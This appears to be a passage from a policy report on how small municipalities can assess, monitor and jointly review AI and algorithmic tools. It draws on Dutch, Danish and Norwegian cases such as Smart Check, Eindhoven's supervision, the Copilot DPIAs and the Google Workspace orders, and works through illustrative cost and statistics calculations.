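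The town also couldn't have found the bias. At Amsterdam's rate, it would get about 35 applications in three months. Suppose the pilot wrongly flagged 20% of men (a guess) and 24.4% of women (22% more). With 800 men and 800 women, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.3 to 8.5 percentage points, so even Amsterdam could barely have distinguished the gap from chance. With 35 applicants, it runs from about −23 to 32 points, which is too wide to show whether men or women were wrongly flagged more often.

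The debt tool's trial already has two of the cheaper parts of Amsterdam's process, a stopping rule set in advance and a run on past cases. The town could also copy two others:

- It could meet three times with people who receive benefits. Their council had doubts about Smart Check about two years before the pilot ended, though partly on principle, and Smart Check's project manager doubted that any version would have won its approval.
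- It could let an alderman, not the project team, decide whether to continue. Teams that have worked on something for years will nearly always want another year.

### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Smart Check treated nationalities roughly equally in a test but was biased against Dutch nationals in live use, even though the city hadn't retrained it in between. An assessment can therefore become outdated even if the software stays the same, and most software changes. If a town repeats its DPIA every three years, as one of the Dutch agencies did, and its supplier updates the product every month, the product will be updated 36 times between assessments.

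All the agencies that Drouen and colleagues interviewed periodically checked their tools in some way. Some checked only that the tool worked technically, while others asked whether it still served its purpose or whether to retire it. But the agencies generally hadn't made the risk of discrimination an explicit part of developing and managing these tools, so a tool could pass every check and still treat people unfairly.

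A public body can also find a problem in a review and change nothing. When Groningen evaluated its welfare fraud filter, it found that much of the data it filtered on had no statistical relation to the result. The city kept using that data because its content was related to the purpose. That may be defensible for a rule that follows from the law, but a resident could reasonably ask why the city still needs the data.

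A small body can more simply monitor the results of its own work. Suppose the supplier improves the debt tool until 60% of the households it flags have serious debts, and the town signs the contract. Each month the social worker phones 50 flagged households and records how many have serious debts. She should expect about 30, though the number will vary by chance. The town could decide in advance to contact the supplier if she finds fewer than 23.

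If the tool hasn't changed, chance alone would trigger this rule about once in five years. If an update cuts the share from 60% to 40%, the rule has about a three in four chance of catching it in the first month. A smaller drop, to 50%, would take about four months on average to catch. This takes almost no extra time, because she makes the calls anyway.

The calls won't reveal households that the tool has stopped finding. To detect those, the debt desk can count the people who come in with serious debts that the tool missed, and check whether the number rises. The town also needs to record the software version each month, or it won't know which update caused a change. A municipal AI policy in the Gemeenteblad (2025), the Dutch official gazette for municipalities, requires tools to log which staff used them, when and how, which would make such counts easier. The same policy forbids testing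 with personal data. That protects residents' privacy, but a town with such a rule couldn't test the debt tool on last year's households before buying it.

Bagchi warns that if a tool flags fewer people than a department expected, the department may be tempted to lower the threshold until it flags enough. The town should treat a lower threshold as a new decision, with its own entry in the assessment, because it changes who gets a call or an inspection.

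### Eindhoven under supervision

A regulator can put pressure on a public body that won't act on its own assessments. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, placed Eindhoven under intensified supervision in March 2023. Its press release, *AP intensifies oversight of Eindhoven municipality* (2023), lists two problems besides the skipped privacy scans: the city was reporting data breaches late or not at all, and it was keeping personal data too long. The city had already submitted an improvement plan, but the AP still had concerns.

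The AP then tracked five indicators, including DPIAs, data breaches and retention periods, and responded to the city's progress reports, for example in *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). Eindhoven News reported during the supervision that the AP found it unclear how far the city had carried out the promised improvements, or how much knowledge and money they would take.

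Bagchi dates the end of the supervision to March 2025. *Intensified surveillance at Eindhoven municipality terminated* (2025), published by PONT Data&Privacy, a Dutch site for privacy professionals, dates it to October. Either way, the supervision lasted at least two years. Its end shows that the regulator was satisfied enough to stop, but not whether the city's DPIAs improved.

Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, reports that Eindhoven employees had put personal data into public AI tools and that the city had reported this as a data leak. Failing to report leaks was one of the original complaints, so the city may have learned something from the supervision, although its staff evidently still needed clearer rules about chatbots.

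Supervision can supply the authority that a data protection officer lacks, but it can't reach many bodies. If the AP kept ten municipalities at a time under such supervision for two years each, it would need about 68 years to get through all 342. Supervision also takes up the supervised body's time. The province of Zuid-Holland has had to report to the AP since April 2024, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Reactie op vijfde voortgangsrapportage traject verscherpt toezicht* (2025) responds to the province's fifth progress report, sent in July 2025. Our town's part-time officer would struggle to write a report about every three months, as the province has done.

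The regulator also depends on people inside the public body to report problems. PONT Data&Privacy reports that Eindhoven's own data protection officer and audit committee had alerted the regulator. If a town's officer works one day a week and hardly knows what the welfare department is doing, the regulator may never hear of a problem.

### What registers and publication add

Publication could put pressure on all public bodies at once, without a regulator having to act. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews the research on whether algorithm registers do this. The most direct evidence it cites is a 2024 Dutch study by Nieuwenhuizen, which described filling in the register as a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" and found that it made civil servants think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed the risks.

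Completing an assessment may be useful even if the published entry is one dull line, because an official who has to fill in "legal basis" may discover that there isn't one. For a town with no other routine for checking this, that could be worth an hour.

The same study found that regulators and watchdog groups got little from the entries. Only 5% of the entries included a fundamental rights assessment, and more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Peljto and colleagues also cite criticism that the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out sensitive ones such as detecting welfare fraud. Critics call this "ethics theater" because it gives residents the impression that somebody is checking.

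de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tried using one entry. They worked with eight people from a Dutch municipality, ombudsman offices and civil society groups, and studied a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. The entry covered the data, the caseworker's role, the relevant laws and the complaints procedure, and recorded that the city had done both a DPIA and a human rights assessment. By mapping the system together, the group still identified dangers that they couldn't have seen from the entry alone, such as wrongly denied benefits and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. Eight people are a small sample, but they were better informed than most residents would be.

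An entry can also go out of date and falsely reassure readers. The national Algoritmeregister listed the analysis of Smart Check's bias among the advantages of the new approach, but the pilot then produced the opposite bias.

Publishing the assessments themselves would give outsiders more information. In March 2023 the Dutch government promised the Senate that public bodies would carry out, repeat and publish human rights assessments of their AI. More than two and a half years later, the interior ministry's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2025) still only recommended the assessments and encouraged publication. The ministry promised to tell the Senate by the end of 2026 whether it would make the assessments more binding.

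There doesn't seem to be a study of how publishing an IAMA affects its quality. The nearest evidence is an evaluation for the same ministry by Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026). The ministry invited dozens of organisations to share completed IAMAs with the researchers, who promised not to identify them. Five organisations sent ten in total. If so few will share their assessments in confidence, few are likely to publish them voluntarily.

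The researchers judged only whether the answers matched the questions and were consistent, not whether they were true. Four of the ten IAMAs were high quality, and the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just keywords. Too often, the answers also took the organisation's perspective instead of that of the people affected. The organisations volunteered and may well have been more confident than others, so the average IAMA is probably worse.

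Yet all the organisations reported that the IAMA had started an ethical discussion that they had previously had much less or not at all. An outsider would not learn this from the six weak documents. Nor could they tell whether the discussion had changed anything, which is another reason to publish the answer to "What did we change because of this assessment?" The answer takes one or two sentences, and a councillor can check it against what the town does.

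## Sharing assessments, specialists and review between bodies

Much of the work that overwhelms a small body is work that other small bodies are doing at the same time. If 40 towns buy the same debt tool and don't cooperate, 40 officials will ask the supplier where its training data came from, 40 lawyers will search the same statutes for a legal ground, and each town will test the tool on too few people to measure bias.

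In 2025 Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, audited how schools in 50 municipalities protect pupils' privacy on digital learning platforms. It found that schools had started using hundreds of digital tools without adequate assessment, and several municipalities said they badly needed stronger coordination.

### What the law allows

Article 35 of the GDPR lets one DPIA cover several similar processing operations with similar high risks, even if they belong to different organisations. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines give the example of several municipalities that each install a similar camera system. A supplier can also write a DPIA for its product. Bodies that use the product may draw on that DPIA, but each still has to assess its own use.

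The word "similar" limits how far towns can share a DPIA. If 39 towns use the debt tool to offer help and the fortieth passes the scores to its fraud inspectors, the fortieth town's use carries different risks and needs its own DPIA.

Article 37 of the GDPR lets several public authorities share one data protection officer, as long as they take account of their structure and size. The GDPR sets no maximum number of authorities, but each must make sure the officer has the resources to do the job.

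The AI Act is looser about the FRIA. Article 27, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a deployer rely on an earlier FRIA or on the supplier's assessment in "similar cases". It doesn't define that term, and its wording doesn't limit the deployer to its own earlier work. But each deployer still has to submit its own results on the EU's template, and a supplier can't know which official will phone the flagged households, how long the town means to use the tool, or where residents can complain.

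### Dividing the work

For the debt tool, the 40 towns could divide the assessment like this.

| Part | Once for all towns | In each town |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier facts | Training data, the definition of "serious debt", planned updates | Which version and settings the town uses |
| Security and contract | Storage, subcontractors, deletion, audit rights | Which staff can open the scores |
| Tests | Pooled error rates, in total and by group | A few phone calls, to check that the tool isn't much worse here |
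| Purpose | Whether national law allows a tool of this kind | What the town will use the scores for, and what it forbids |
| Residents affected | Groups whose records tend to mislead the tool | How many of them live here, and what they think of it |
| Staffing | Hours of work per 100 flagged households | Who makes the calls, and who replaces her |
| Appeal | A model letter and complaint form | Who answers complaints, and how fast |

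A wrong answer in the middle column usually has the same cause in every town, so one good specialist can find it for all of them, but the answers in the right-hand column depend on people the specialist has never met. The legal ground is probably the best part to share, because it was the weakest part of the Dutch cities' documents and national law is the same in all 40 towns.

Schram and colleagues proposed several tasks of the middle kind for the 342 Dutch municipalities. Their association would ask all municipal software suppliers whether their systems comply with the AI Act, and record the answers in a shared software catalogue. It would make collective agreements with the large suppliers about the information in their instructions for use, and add the same requirements to the municipalities' standard purchasing conditions. Municipalities would develop monitoring plans together and fill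 them in locally.

### Dutch central negotiation

The Dutch central government already does this for a few very large suppliers. Its supplier management organisation, SLM Rijk, pools the ministries' negotiating power and sets terms for the whole central government, according to Digital Government. One of its teams, at the justice ministry, deals with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The team commissions a DPIA of a product, raises the high risks with the supplier, and later checks whether the supplier has reduced them.

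Google Workspace, Google's office software, shows how long this can take. Rijksoverheid's *Google Workspace DPIA for Dutch DPA* (2021) is 170 pages long. According to Privacy Company's *Dutch Government Consults Data Protection Authority on Privacy Risks of Google Workspace*, SLM Rijk then negotiated tighter privacy terms, and Google clarified its role as a processor, which handles data on the customer's behalf. SLM Rijk established that Google had carried out all the agreed measures shortly after 9 June 2023, more than two years after the report came out, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024). A town of 20,000 could not have written the report or kept up the negotiations.

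Similar negotiations led Amazon to reduce seven high risks in its cloud service, according to Privacy Company's *New DPIA and DTIA on AWS for the Dutch government*. Privacy Company, a consultancy, carried out the DPIA, so it isn't a neutral judge of the result, but it and SLM Rijk publish their findings.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the case closest to what towns now buy. SLM Rijk's memo *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (December 2024) reported four high risks, most of which came from Microsoft's lack of openness about what it did with personal data. SLM Rijk had repeatedly suggested measures, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments. SLM Rijk therefore concluded that government organisations couldn't yet use Copilot in line with the law, though they could continue small, controlled pilots.

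SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, took part in the same work and went further. Staff and students needed their institution's permission to use Copilot, and SURF advised institutions to refuse it, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant* (2025).

Nine months later Microsoft had taken or announced measures against all four high risks. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium and nine low risks. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and Microsoft's 18-month retention of certain usage data. SURF now advised institutions to consider limited use. We can't know whether Microsoft would have acted without the two refusals, since other customers also complain, but its changes matched the risks the Dutch reviewers had identified.

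Pooling had limits even when a whole government backed it. Kimmijser (2026), a Microsoft manager, reports in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that the May 2026 reassessment left the advice and the two medium risks unchanged. Microsoft still kept the data for up to 18 months and maintained that this complied with the GDPR.

The central DPIA also left each organisation with a lot of work. Copilot searches an organisation's existing files, so SLM Rijk told organisations to train their staff, control who has access to what, and put their data in order. For municipalities, *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), from their joint information security service, IBD, turned the findings into local tasks, such as restricting access to shared documents and limiting the storage of the questions that staff type in. A town could act on that note without reading the full DPIA, but it would still have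 to check whether the terms SLM Rijk negotiated for the ministries apply to its own contract.

SLM Rijk started a central human rights assessment of Copilot using the IAMA but stopped halfway because the method was poorly suited to a general-purpose assistant. The revised IAMA advises assessing specific uses, which leaves the human rights assessment to each body.

SURF has also commissioned a DPIA for EduGenAI, an AI system for Dutch education, before the system was finished. Privacy Company advised on its risks during development (*New DPIA on EduGenAI*, 2025). The DPIA identified 12 known risks, but accuracy and the effect on human rights could not yet be tested. Early joint assessment makes changes easier but leaves less to test.

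### Denmark's 53 municipalities

The Danish case began in 2019, when a father in Helsingør, a municipality north of Copenhagen, complained that his child's school had created a YouTube account for the child, according to DKNYT, a Danish news service on public administration. The case concerned Google's Chromebook laptops and Workspace for Education, its office software for schools. These are not mainly AI products, but the municipality needed a DPIA for them in the same way. On 14 July 2022 the Danish regulator, also called Datatilsynet, banned Helsingør from using them to process personal data. EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022) lists Article 35, the DPIA duty, among the provisions Helsingør had infringed.

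The regulator suspended the ban in September and instead ordered Helsingør to change its contract with Google, describe all the data flows, update its DPIA and make a dated plan to fix whatever was still unlawful. By 24 October the regulator had given the same four orders to 52 other municipalities, including Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, and the island of Læsø, which has fewer than 2,000 inhabitants. All had to comply by 3 November, which gave some of them less than two weeks.

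Læsø could hardly have mapped Google's data flows in that time, or even in a year. The municipalities' association, KL, and their joint IT company, KOMBIT, answered for all 53 municipalities instead. According to Datatilsynet's *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024), KL sent a first answer on the deadline, then decided it wasn't good enough and twice asked for more time. The final version, with 32 annexes, arrived on 30 June 2023, two weeks after the regulator had sent a reminder. This was nearly eight months after the original deadline, but the regulator had one joint answer to review instead of 53.

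The mapping turned up facts that a small school department would probably have missed. Google acted as a processor for the documents that pupils wrote in Workspace. But it decided for itself how to use data from the laptop's operating system and browser, and the municipalities had no contract with Google covering either one. Google's general terms applied instead, and these were an agreement with the individual user, in this case a schoolchild and the child's parents.

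In January 2024 the regulator accepted the description of the data flows and recognised that the municipalities' work had already changed the products and the contract terms. For instance, KL had obtained draft contract wording under which Google would not use pupils' documents for marketing or to improve its products. The regulator also found that the municipalities could lawfully pass pupils' data to Google to deliver the service and keep it secure, but that the Danish school act didn't clearly allow them to pass it on for improving Google's products, measuring their performance or developing new ones. The regulator ordered the municipalities to fix this by 1 August.

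In June, weeks before that deadline, Google promised KL that it would stop collecting and using pupils' data, according to DKNYT. The promise presumably covers only the purposes the regulator had objected to, since the products need some data to work. The regulator accepted the solution but wanted clearer contracts.

On 29 January 2026 the regulator expressed serious criticism of 51 municipalities because they hadn't properly considered and documented what Google's subcontractors outside the EU did with the data. Goldschmieding (2026) writes in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark* that, in the regulator's view, the municipalities could have avoided the affair by making the usual assessments before buying the products.

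The Danish case is good evidence that a joint response from municipalities can lead a large supplier to change its product, but their leverage came from the regulator. Ignoring the regulator's order can lead to a fine or up to six months in prison, so the municipalities couldn't simply carry on if Google refused. They also did this work years after the schools started using the laptops.

### The GovAI Coalition

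Kuehnert and colleagues report that the GovAI Coalition, which has no regulator or ministry behind it, has grown to more than 600 public bodies, and that more than 50 suppliers take part in its activities. The coalition pools questions, contract wording and forms completed by suppliers, so a small city can start with documents it would never have written itself.

The coalition shares the forms but doesn't rate the answers, so its 600 members have to interpret them separately, and early signs suggest that they often struggle. If 100 members consider the same product and each spends two hours on its form, they use 200 hours in total and may still not notice that no test supports the accuracy figure. One reviewer with the right skills could record that in an afternoon, and the registry could show the note next to the form.

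Of the three designs, this one has the least evidence that it has changed products. Many members now ask suppliers questions they didn't ask before, and its Vendor Agreement can improve a contract if the supplier signs. In practice, suppliers need to complete the form to sell to members, but a weak form meets that requirement as well as a good one.

### What sharing saves

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how many hours joint or separate assessments take, and the Dutch and Danish cases include only page counts, dates and team sizes. The numbers below are therefore guesses.

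Assume a town working alone needs 80 hours to assess the debt tool. It spends about 40 on the form, 33 on the trial phone calls and the rest on getting answers from the supplier. A joint assessment takes a central team 300 hours. Each town then spends 20 hours, about 15 on the local questions, three on phoning ten flagged households and two on reading the joint part.

| Towns | Hours if each works alone | Hours with a joint assessment |
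|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 320 |
| 5 | 400 | 400 |
| 6 | 480 | 420 |
| 40 | 3,200 | 1,100 |

Sharing saves time once at least six towns take part. With 40 towns, each saves more than 50 hours, which is over a month of work for a data protection officer who works one day a week.

The towns also get better evidence for less work. Forty towns that phone ten households each make 400 calls. If 70% of those households have no serious debt, the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 74%, compared with 61% to 79% for one town that makes 100 calls. Ten calls also give each town a rough local check. If the tool works as well there as elsewhere, the chance that none of the ten households has serious debts is about 3%. One of the 40 towns will probably get that result by chance, so a town that gets it should make more calls before it cancels anything.

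The 300 hours for the joint part are the least certain number. SURF's supplier compliance team started in January 2024 with ten employees, according to SURF's presentation *Balancing big tech demands, community & values*. Ten people work perhaps 16,000 hours a year. If a tenth of that went to Copilot, the joint part took 1,600 hours, and on the other assumptions sharing would save time only with 27 or more bodies. With 40 towns, the joint part could take up to 2,400 hours before sharing took more time than working alone.

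Six is a low number, so the arithmetic isn't the main obstacle. Copilot gets a central DPIA because nearly every Dutch public body is a possible customer, but no ministry looks after a debt tool from a small supplier. Somebody has to find out who the other customers are, and the first town to assess the tool has the most work and nobody to share it with. The simplest solution may be for the town to require a list of the supplier's public customers before it signs. The first town could also publish the general part of its assessment separately from the local part, so that the second town can check the general part and add to it.

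### One error in forty towns

A mistake in a joint assessment affects everyone who relies on it. Suppose a town working alone has a 60% chance of overlooking the tenants who pay their landlord in cash, while the central team, which has more time and expertise, has a 20% chance. If the 40 towns work alone, about 24 will miss the problem. If they all use the central team's assessment, the average falls to eight, but there is a 20% chance that all 40 will miss it.

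Denmark shows that many bodies can make the same error, as the regulator criticised 51 municipalities at once for the same gap. But working separately had done little to protect them. All 53 municipalities in the case had decided individually to start using the same products without adequate analyses, because they relied on the same standard product and the same contract. Bodies that separately copy the same brochure also share its errors, and nobody can correct them for all of those bodies.

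The remedy is to let the towns report back. If each of the 40 towns independently has a 10% chance of finding the problem through its local work, the chance that at least one finds it is more than 98%. The discovery helps the other 39 only if the town knows whom to tell and the central team updates the joint part. SURF asks institutions that use Copilot to send it a copy of every complaint about inaccurate personal data, which is a low-effort way to collect such reports.

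A joint assessment also needs a version number and a date on every page. If the supplier changes the tool in March and the central team updates the assessment in April, a town that downloaded the assessment in February has one that describes the old version of the tool.

### Skipped local steps and responsibility

A town official who reads only the headline of a favourable joint verdict may think the work is finished and miss the conditions that most central verdicts have. Copilot's nine low risks are low only if the institution takes the recommended measures, such as blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine. *Dutch review clears Google Cloud for public sector use* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in July 2026 SLM Rijk found no known high risks in Google Cloud, again provided that users apply the recommended measures.

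In Denmark, KL specified how municipalities should set up Google's products. In 2026 the regulator warned that any municipality that hadn't followed this specification was probably breaking the law. There is no public count of how many had followed it.

Removing the local step altogether helps most. If the supplier ships the debt tool with the fraud department's access already blocked, 40 towns don't have to remember to block it. For the steps that remain, the joint contract can require each town to complete its local page before the supplier opens the town's account. The central team can also check a few towns each year. If ten of the 40 have skipped a step, checking five at random has almost an 80% chance of finding at least one.

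Sharing an assessment doesn't transfer legal responsibility. The Danish regulator saw considerable synergy in joint assessments and encouraged associations to write codes of conduct for their members. But it stressed that a municipality that joins a code keeps all its duties, especially if it uses a system for purposes other than those assumed in the joint assessment. It addressed its orders to the 53 municipalities, even though KL had written their answer. SURF likewise treats its DPIAs as advice to institutions, which remain ultimately responsible.

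The Danish decision also rules out Google's market position and the use of a standard product as excuses for breaking the rules. Iceland's regulator examined Google Workspace for Education in the country's five largest municipalities and, as EDPB's *Icelandic SA* records, fined one of them €16,590. That municipality, Reykjanesbær, is about the size of our invented town.

An official can be legally responsible without feeling responsible. An alderman who receives a long report from a national team will probably sign it unread, because people who know more seem to have already decided. Our town could instead give the alderman a single page with the few decisions that only the town can make: what the scores are for, who will phone people, and what result would make the town stop. Those are political questions, which an alderman can answer without technical knowledge.

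### Shared data protection officers

A shared officer may end up covering too many towns. There doesn't seem to be a study of how often this happens, but some arithmetic suggests when it would.

Five towns that each employ an officer for one day a week together pay for about 1,850 hours a year, the same as one full-time shared officer. At the earlier guess of ten new systems a year per town and 20 hours of advice on each, the advice takes 1,000 hours under either arrangement. But if six of the ten systems are the same in all five towns, a shared officer can advise on each of these once and spend three more hours per system in each town on local details, which cuts the total to 610 hours. If the towns have no software in common, sharing an officer saves no time, and adding five more towns would raise the total to 2,000 hours, more than one officer works in a year.

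| Work in the five towns | Five separate officers | One shared officer |
|---|---|---|
| Six common systems | 600 hours | 210 hours |
| Four systems that differ per town | 400 hours | 400 hours |
| Total | 1,000 hours | 610 hours |

So towns should share an officer with towns that use the same suppliers, which aren't always their neighbours.

A shared officer also depends less on any one head of welfare, which makes it easier to object. But an officer who visits five town halls hears less from staff informally, and the Dutch regulator's supervision of Eindhoven depended partly on information from an insider. A fixed weekly day in each town hall, plus a named colleague who reports new software between visits, would help the officer stay informed.

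Sharing can also keep officers from reviewing DPIAs they helped to write. If ten towns share two full-time officers, each officer can be the official adviser for five towns and help with drafting in the other five. This takes the same number of hours as ten part-time officers. Towns that don't want to share staff could swap drafts with a neighbour for review. Neighbours may be reluctant to criticise each other, so the reviewer should have to write down at least one thing that the town ought to change.

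Shared specialists can also get a legal question answered for many bodies at once. Danish municipalities have a joint secretariat that supervises the companies that process data for them. It repeatedly found contracts in which a company reserved the right to transfer data outside the EU in special cases, and it asked the regulator what such clauses meant. The regulator published an answer that applies to every municipality. They should look for such open wording, ask the supplier what it means, and then either explicitly forbid the transfers or remove the clause. According to Goldschmieding, a municipality that leaves an unclear clause in place could be criminally liable. A small town working alone would probably not have noticed the clause or asked the regulator about it.

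### A reviewer that can refuse

Small bodies are short of both time and the authority to refuse a product. Working together gives them that authority only if someone in the arrangement can reject a product. In the Dutch case, SLM Rijk concluded that government bodies couldn't use Copilot lawfully yet, and SURF told institutions not to switch it on. In the Danish case, the regulator banned the products and later set a deadline. Both suppliers then made changes. In the GovAI Coalition, nobody can reject a product for all members, and suppliers have continued to submit forms without test results.

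The three cases compared here differ in many other ways. Microsoft and Google are also far larger than most suppliers of municipal software, and Dutch ministries are larger customers than towns. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because a supplier that may lose 40 towns at once has a much stronger reason to find its error rates than one that may lose a single town of 20,000.

The Dutch refusals were only advice, and the public documents don't show how many organisations followed them. Forty towns could go further by agreeing in advance not to order the debt tool under the joint contract until the reviewer has approved it. The reviewer should explain each refusal by listing what the supplier has to change, as with the four Copilot risks, and say whether small trials may continue.

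The reviewer also has to be independent of the people who want the product. KL was a good negotiator because it represented municipalities that wanted to keep their laptops, but for the same reason it would have been a poor reviewer. SURF has a similar difficulty with EduGenAI, because it commissioned a DPIA on a product it wanted to succeed. Its principles for all DPIAs are that the research is independent and that it always publishes the result, so outsiders can check it. For the debt tool, a team from a few of the 40 towns could do the joint assessment, and the towns could pay someone with no stake in the purchase to review it. If the review took 40 hours, each town would pay for one.

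Where no such reviewer exists, a regulator can sometimes review a system before it goes live. In October 2026 Norway's Datatilsynet concluded that three municipalities, Kongsvinger, Stange and Ringsaker, can use AI in child welfare (Blom 2026, *Historisk KI-gjennomgang*). Each has fewer than 40,000 inhabitants, and child welfare is among the most sensitive work a municipality does. Other Norwegian municipalities can learn from the report, but the conclusion covers only those three and the use that Datatilsynet examined.

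The central reviewer may also wrongly reject a tool because of a risk that hardly exists in one town, for instance one where almost nobody rents privately. That town should be able to buy the tool outside the joint contract. Its alderman would have to explain to the council in writing why the town disagrees with the reviewer, and the town would have to do the full 80 hours of work itself.
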